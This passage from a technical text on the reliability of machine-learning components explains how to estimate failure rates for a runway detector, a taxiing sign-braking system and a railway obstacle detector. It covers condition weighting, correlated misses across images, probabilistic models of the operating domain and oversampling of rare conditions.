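Pai defines a learned model's failure probability as the long-run share of wrong outputs when inputs arrive as often as they do in service:

R(P_op) = Σ ℓ(x) P_op(x)

The sum runs over all possible inputs x. As before, ℓ(x) is 1 if the model errs on x and 0 otherwise, and P_op(x) is the probability of x in service. For continuous inputs, an integral replaces the sum. A model that no longer learns always gives the same output for the same input, so the only randomness is in which input comes next.

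Nobody can evaluate this sum over all possible images, so engineers group the inputs by condition:

R(P_op) = Σ P_op(c) q_c

Here q_c is the miss rate in condition c. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) uses this weighted average for systems that shut down nuclear reactors, where the conditions are kinds of plant incident. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extends a method from *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021). The method divides the input space itself into cells so small that one label is correct throughout each, then estimates how often the classifier errs in each cell. This captures differences within a named condition,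 but it also requires estimating how often service inputs fall into each cell, which is much harder than counting low-sun landings.

The domain affects the frequencies because the sum covers only permitted landings. Suppose 30 of an airline's 100 landings are at night, 14 are in low sun and 56 are in high sun. The crew must switch the detector off at night, so low sun accounts for 14 of the 70 permitted landings, or 20%. The assurance case needs a separate argument that crews do switch it off.

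### The runway example

Suppose the company tests the detector on 10,000 new images with the same mix as its training data, 9,900 in high sun and 100 in low sun. The detector misses 10 runways in high sun (0.1%) and 5 in low sun (5%, worse than the 2% in earlier examples). The expected miss rates are:

| Landings | High sun | Low sun | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the company's data | 99% | 1% | 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5% = 0.149% |
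| Operator with more low sun | 80% | 20% | 0.80 × 0.1% + 0.20 × 5% = 1.08% |

The operator's rate is about seven times the rate in the company's tests, although the model is the same and every landing is inside the same domain.

The 1.08% is also uncertain, because the low-sun rate rests on only five misses. The exact 95% interval for 5 misses in 100 independent images runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%. With the high-sun rate held fixed, the operator's overall rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 2.3%. Varying the high-sun rate across its own 95% interval changes the overall rate by less than 0.1 percentage points either way. If the 100 low-sun images show only four runways, they are not independent and the true interval is wider.

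The company can get the same estimate by reweighting individual test images. Each image receives the weight P_op(c)/P_data(c), which is 0.20/0.01 = 20 for low sun and 0.80/0.99 ≈ 0.81 for high sun. The ten high-sun misses then count as about 8 and the five low-sun misses as 100, which gives 108 in 10,000. More than 90% of the estimate therefore comes from the five low-sun misses.

Reweighting by sun elevation assumes that the low-sun landings in the tests resemble the operator's. If the test crew photographed runways with the sun at 8° and the operator usually lands with it at 2°, the 5% failure rate may be far too low. Wiesbrock recommends dividing conditions until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each group, but concedes that engineers can hardly do this systematically. Dividing conditions more finely also leaves fewer test images in each group.

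### Permitted conditions without data

Reweighting fails if a permitted condition has no test data, because calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. Suppose 2% of the operator's landings combine low sun with snow, but no test image shows that combination. The other 98% of landings contribute 0.80 × 0.1% + 0.18 × 5% = 0.98% to the overall miss rate. The untested 2% could add between 0 and 2 percentage points, so the tests support only a range from 0.98% to 2.98%, before allowing for chance error.

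Learning theory offers a bound on the error rate under a changed distribution, which Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A survey on domain adaptation theory*, trace to the work of Ben-David and colleagues. For a model that gives yes-or-no answers, the bound is

R(P_op) ≤ R(P_data) + ½d + λ

Two models of the same type may give different outputs for some images, and those images may be more or less common in service than in the data. The quantity d is twice the largest such difference in frequency over all pairs of models. The term λ is the lowest sum of errors on the two distributions that any single model of this type could achieve.

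In the runway example, only the share of low-sun images changes, from 1% to 20%, so ½d is at most 0.19. It equals 0.19 if two models of this type disagree on exactly the low-sun images, and the bound on the miss rate is then 19.1% plus λ. This is far above the reweighted estimate of 1.08% because the bound does not use the measured miss rate in low sun.

Estimating d from samples adds another term to the bound. With 100,000 unlabelled images from each distribution and a VC dimension of 1,000 (the measure of model complexity in EASA's generalisation bound), this term is about 2. No error rate can exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative.

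To calculate λ, the company would need correct labels for images from service, and it has none for snow. Redko and colleagues mark most of the bounds in their survey as containing a term that nobody can estimate from the available data. They also warn that making the two sets of inputs more alike may not help if no model performs well on both.

*Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) describes a related danger when training itself makes the two distributions look alike. A model can match them while swapping the labels, so the measured error and the difference between the distributions are both low but the answers in service are wrong. The paper offers a bound that can guarantee correct answers on some inputs in regions with no training data. The guarantee requires assumptions about how smoothly the model's features vary and how the data for different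 labels are connected and separated. Some of these assumptions concern unseen data, so the company would have to defend them with knowledge of runways and snow.

### From a safety limit to single images

The runway calculation starts from test results and works towards a failure rate. Pai goes the other way and derives a requirement for single images from a limit on system failures. His example is an emergency braking system that uses a camera to find "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis. He considers only its warning to the crew, who remain the main safeguard. The derivation runs as follows:

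| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Limit for a failure with minor effects | 0.001 per flight hour |
| Part allocated to missed signs | 0.0004 per flight |
| Limit after allowing for two signs per flight | 0.0002 |
| Images of each sign | 12 |
| Detections needed to confirm the sign | At least 6 |
| Highest miss rate per image that meets the limit | About 0.124 |
| Required miss rate per image | At most 0.1 |

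With an average flight of four hours, 0.001 per hour is 0.004 per flight, so the 0.0004 allocated to missed signs is a tenth of the total. The average of two signs per flight is an exposure assumption. At an airport where aircraft pass eight signs, the same allocation would allow a probability of only 0.00005 of missing each one.

The system misses a sign if at least 7 of the 12 images are misses. If each image has the same miss probability p, independently of the others, the probability of missing the sign is

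P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. Setting this to 0.0002 gives p ≈ 0.124. At the required value of 0.1, the probability of missing a sign is about 0.00005, a quarter of the limit.

Pai also calculates how many test images are needed to check the miss rate. He wants the measured rate to be within 0.012 of the true rate, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, with a probability of at least 0.999. Under Hoeffding's inequality, this requires 26,393 independent images from a representative distribution. He leaves out false alarms and acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

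Pai requires inputs in service to be "in-ODD", meaning consistent with the defined input space, and "in-distribution", which he ties to the intended function considered during development. He expects the processing before the model, or the wider system architecture, to ensure this. Even if every image met both conditions, the overall miss rate could still rise above 0.1, because difficult but permitted images could become more common. Pai recognises the risk of drift and proposes to address it by defining the ODD carefully and considering how long the input distribution will stay stable.

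### Misses that occur together

The binomial formula treats the 12 images as independent, but they come from one short approach. At the assumed taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft covers about 66 m while the pilot reacts and brakes. The system has to work from 85 m away, which leaves about 19 m, or 1.2 seconds, for all 12 images. Glare or dirt that hides the sign in one image will probably hide it in the next.

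The same average miss rate of 10% per image can produce very different results:

| How the misses occur | Probability of missing the sign |
|---|---|
| Independently, at 10% in every image | 0.00005 |
| At 90% on the 2% of approaches with glare, and 8.4% on the others | 0.02 |
| In all 12 images or in none | 0.1 |

With glare, the probability is 100 times the limit of 0.0002, and with complete dependence it is 500 times the limit. Meeting the requirement for single images is therefore not enough to meet the requirement for signs. It is also not necessary, because a detector that missed exactly every other image would fail the image requirement but never miss a sign.

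Pai acknowledges that the images are dependent, but argues that independence serves only to set the requirements, which engineers must then verify with realistic, dependent data. He also requires the probability of missing a sign to be below 0.0002, and checking this would expose the problem with glare. However, that check needs far more evidence than the check on single images. To show with 95% confidence that the probability is below 0.0002, the system would have to detect the sign on every one of about 15,000 independent approaches. The 26,393 images could come from as few as 2,200 approaches, at 12 images per approach, although they would then lack the independence that the calculation requires.

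Behaviour between perfect and consistently wrong can still breach the limit, as in the example with glare, so Pai's further argument that random behaviour lies between these extremes does not justify the image requirement.

His assumption that all 12 images have the same miss rate is also doubtful, because the sign looks almost 30% larger by the end of the 19 m. This is less serious, because if the images were independent and the average miss rate stayed at 10%, unequal rates would make seven or more misses less likely than equal rates would.

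Research on road vehicles supports the concern about dependence. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) calls the assumption of independence unrealistic when detections are frequent and describes results at nearby times as highly correlated. In simulations of a car following another vehicle, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that the length of the gaps between detections affected collisions much more than the overall detection rate. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough.

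The link between single images and sequences can also differ by condition. *The missing link* (2021) therefore proposes a separate formula for each condition. In its example, rain or snow can cause repeated errors in locating an oncoming car, which lead to a wrong estimate of the car's speed and a dangerous left turn. For the braking system, the assurance case could state one probability of missing a sign in glare and another in ordinary light, then weight each by how often aircraft meet that condition.

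Whole approaches may be dependent too, for example if many pass the same few signs. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) show how assessors can account for their doubts about independence in a conservative bound when testing reveals no failures.

### A probabilistic model of the domain

All these estimates need an exposure model. For two levels of sun, a table is enough, but a railway obstacle detector may encounter thousands of combinations of weather, track, signals and traffic. Wiesbrock, who proposed in September 2026 to add probabilities to the ODD, describes a way to build such a model without estimating every combination separately:

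1. Engineers list the objects and conditions in the domain and divide their values into classes, such as snow, heavy rain, rain and dry weather.
2. They enter the overall frequencies of each condition, ignoring all the others.
3. They link conditions that depend on each other. A link can be a rule, such as "no snow when it is warm", or a function, such as one that gives the usual temperature at each time of day.
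4. A program calculates probabilities for the combinations, keeping the frequencies from step 2 and following the links as closely as possible.
5. The program draws test cases from these probabilities, and a simulator turns them into scenes.

To link temperature T to time of day t, let F(t) be the usual temperature at time t. The program finds the joint distribution that has the required frequencies of T and t and the smallest average value of |T − F(t)|. This is an optimal transport problem, which standard software can solve. The solution stays as close to the curve T = F(t) as the frequencies allow, so it may give no probability to a cold afternoon. Engineers can therefore add noise, which spreads the probability around the curve while preserving the overall frequencies.

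The links between conditions can change a failure estimate considerably. Suppose 20% of landings have low sun, 10% have snow, and the detector misses half the runways when both occur. Landings with both contribute between 0 and 5 percentage points to the overall miss rate, depending on how the model links low sun and snow, which an engineer may have decided by judgement. Wiesbrock notes that engineers can check the assumed frequencies and links against observed statistics.

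For the probabilities in his railway example, he takes average weather frequencies for Germany from meteorological data and wind speeds from a standard family of distributions, and expects railway institutes to supply figures on types of line and curves. Where he has no better figure, he often assumes that all values are equally likely, as with the number of track sections and the behaviour of trains and cars. He also leaves out dependencies between vehicles, including the fact that drivers usually slow down near a crossing. Test cases drawn from the model match its distribution but may not be representative of any actual railway.

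Wiesbrock showed that the method can generate varied scenes with tracks, signals, stations and moving vehicles. An exploratory research project also used a rudimentary model to render prototype test cases for a railway object detector. In a small earlier experiment, his group found that even rough probabilities gave better test statistics than choosing combinations evenly. But he leaves an in-depth trial on a concrete AI system and a comparison with conventional testing for future work. Nobody has yet shown that a failure rate calculated from such a model matches the rate in service.

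The model also helps a team decide how many tests to run. Suppose the limit is one failure in 1,000 and the system's true failure rate is half that. By Wiesbrock's formula, the team needs about 31,500 random tests to limit the risk of rejecting this system to 5%, and the risk of accepting one that fails at the limit to 5% as well. If the limit is one in a million instead, the team needs about 31.5 million tests, which is one reason Wiesbrock relies on simulation.

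An overall failure rate can meet its limit while the rate for one group is much higher. In Wiesbrock's example, a railway system may miss at most 1 person in 100 million. It misses 1 in 10 billion people with light skin and 2 in 100 million with dark skin. If both groups are equally common, the average is about 1 in 100 million, but the system is 200 times as likely to miss a person with dark skin. He therefore requires the limit to hold for each group, and draws test cases for a group from the model with skin colour held fixed. The runway company could likewise set a limit for low sun alone, which would not change with the timetable.

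Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, use a probabilistic model of the ODD while a car parks itself. Their network combines conditions such as fog, lighting and road surface with evidence about the machine learning model and its data. Given the conditions the car currently measures, the network returns an estimate of safety and its variance. This estimate helps determine the car's next action, but an operator who wants the failure rate over a year has to average such estimates over the conditions the car will meet.

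### Testing rare and severe conditions

Test data sampled in proportion to service contain few examples of rare conditions, and failures in some of those conditions do serious harm. Suppose a condition occurs on 1 landing in 10,000, the detector misses half the runways in it, and each miss does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, perhaps because the crew has no time to recover. The condition adds only 0.005 percentage points to the operator's miss rate of 1.08%. But it accounts for nearly a third of the total harm. Measured in ordinary misses, it contributes 0.0001 × 0.5 × 100 = 0.005 per landing, compared with 0.0108 from all other conditions. A team should therefore test the condition far more often than it occurs in service.

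Oversampling can also make the overall estimate more precise. For the operator with 20% low sun, the choice of 10,000 test images affects the standard error, the typical size of the chance error:

| Low-sun images | High-sun images | Raw miss rate | Reweighted miss rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9,900 | 0.149% | 1.08% | 0.44 percentage points |
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 1.08% | 1.08% | 0.10 percentage points |
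| 6,300 | 3,700 | 3.19% | 1.08% | 0.07 percentage points |

The last row is close to the best split. It includes more low-sun images than a sample drawn from service would, because the detector's results vary more in low sun. Weighting by the operator's shares, as in stratified sampling, corrects the raw miss rate of 3.19%. The team would increase the share of severe conditions further to minimise error in the estimate of total harm.

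The correction works only if the team chooses images by condition, without regard to whether the detector fails on them. Dong and colleagues distinguish testing to assess reliability from testing to find as many faults as possible. If engineers search for low-sun images that the detector gets wrong and add them to the test set, the measured failure rate in low sun will be too high, and weighting by the share of low-sun landings will not correct it. They can use those images to improve the model, but should measure the failure rate on a separate random sample of low-sun landings.

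Extra tests also protect the estimate against a wrong exposure model. Bishop and Povyakalo consider 3,000 tests without a failure, divided among five conditions, one of which has only 6 tests. If service matches the test mix, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 0.001. For conditions with enough tests, a simple conservative bound is

q = max(pᵢ/nᵢ) × ln(1/α)

where pᵢ is a condition's share in service, nᵢ is its number of tests, and α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. The condition with the fewest tests relative to its frequency determines the bound, because failures there are the easiest to have missed.

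If the rare condition's share rises from 0.2% to 10.2%, the exact bound on the failure rate rises to about 0.04, 40 times its original value, although no test has failed. If any one condition may become more common by up to 10 percentage points, adding 300 tests of the rare condition, a tenth of the original total, limits the increase in the bound to a factor of 2.3. The largest increase then comes from a different condition becoming more common. With 300 extra tests of each of the five conditions, the original bound holds for any such change.

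This formula applies only to tests without failures, so the company cannot use it for the runway detector, which has missed some runways. The company can still plan in the same way. If it does not know whether 5% or 30% of a future customer's landings will be in low sun, it can collect enough low-sun images for the higher figure.
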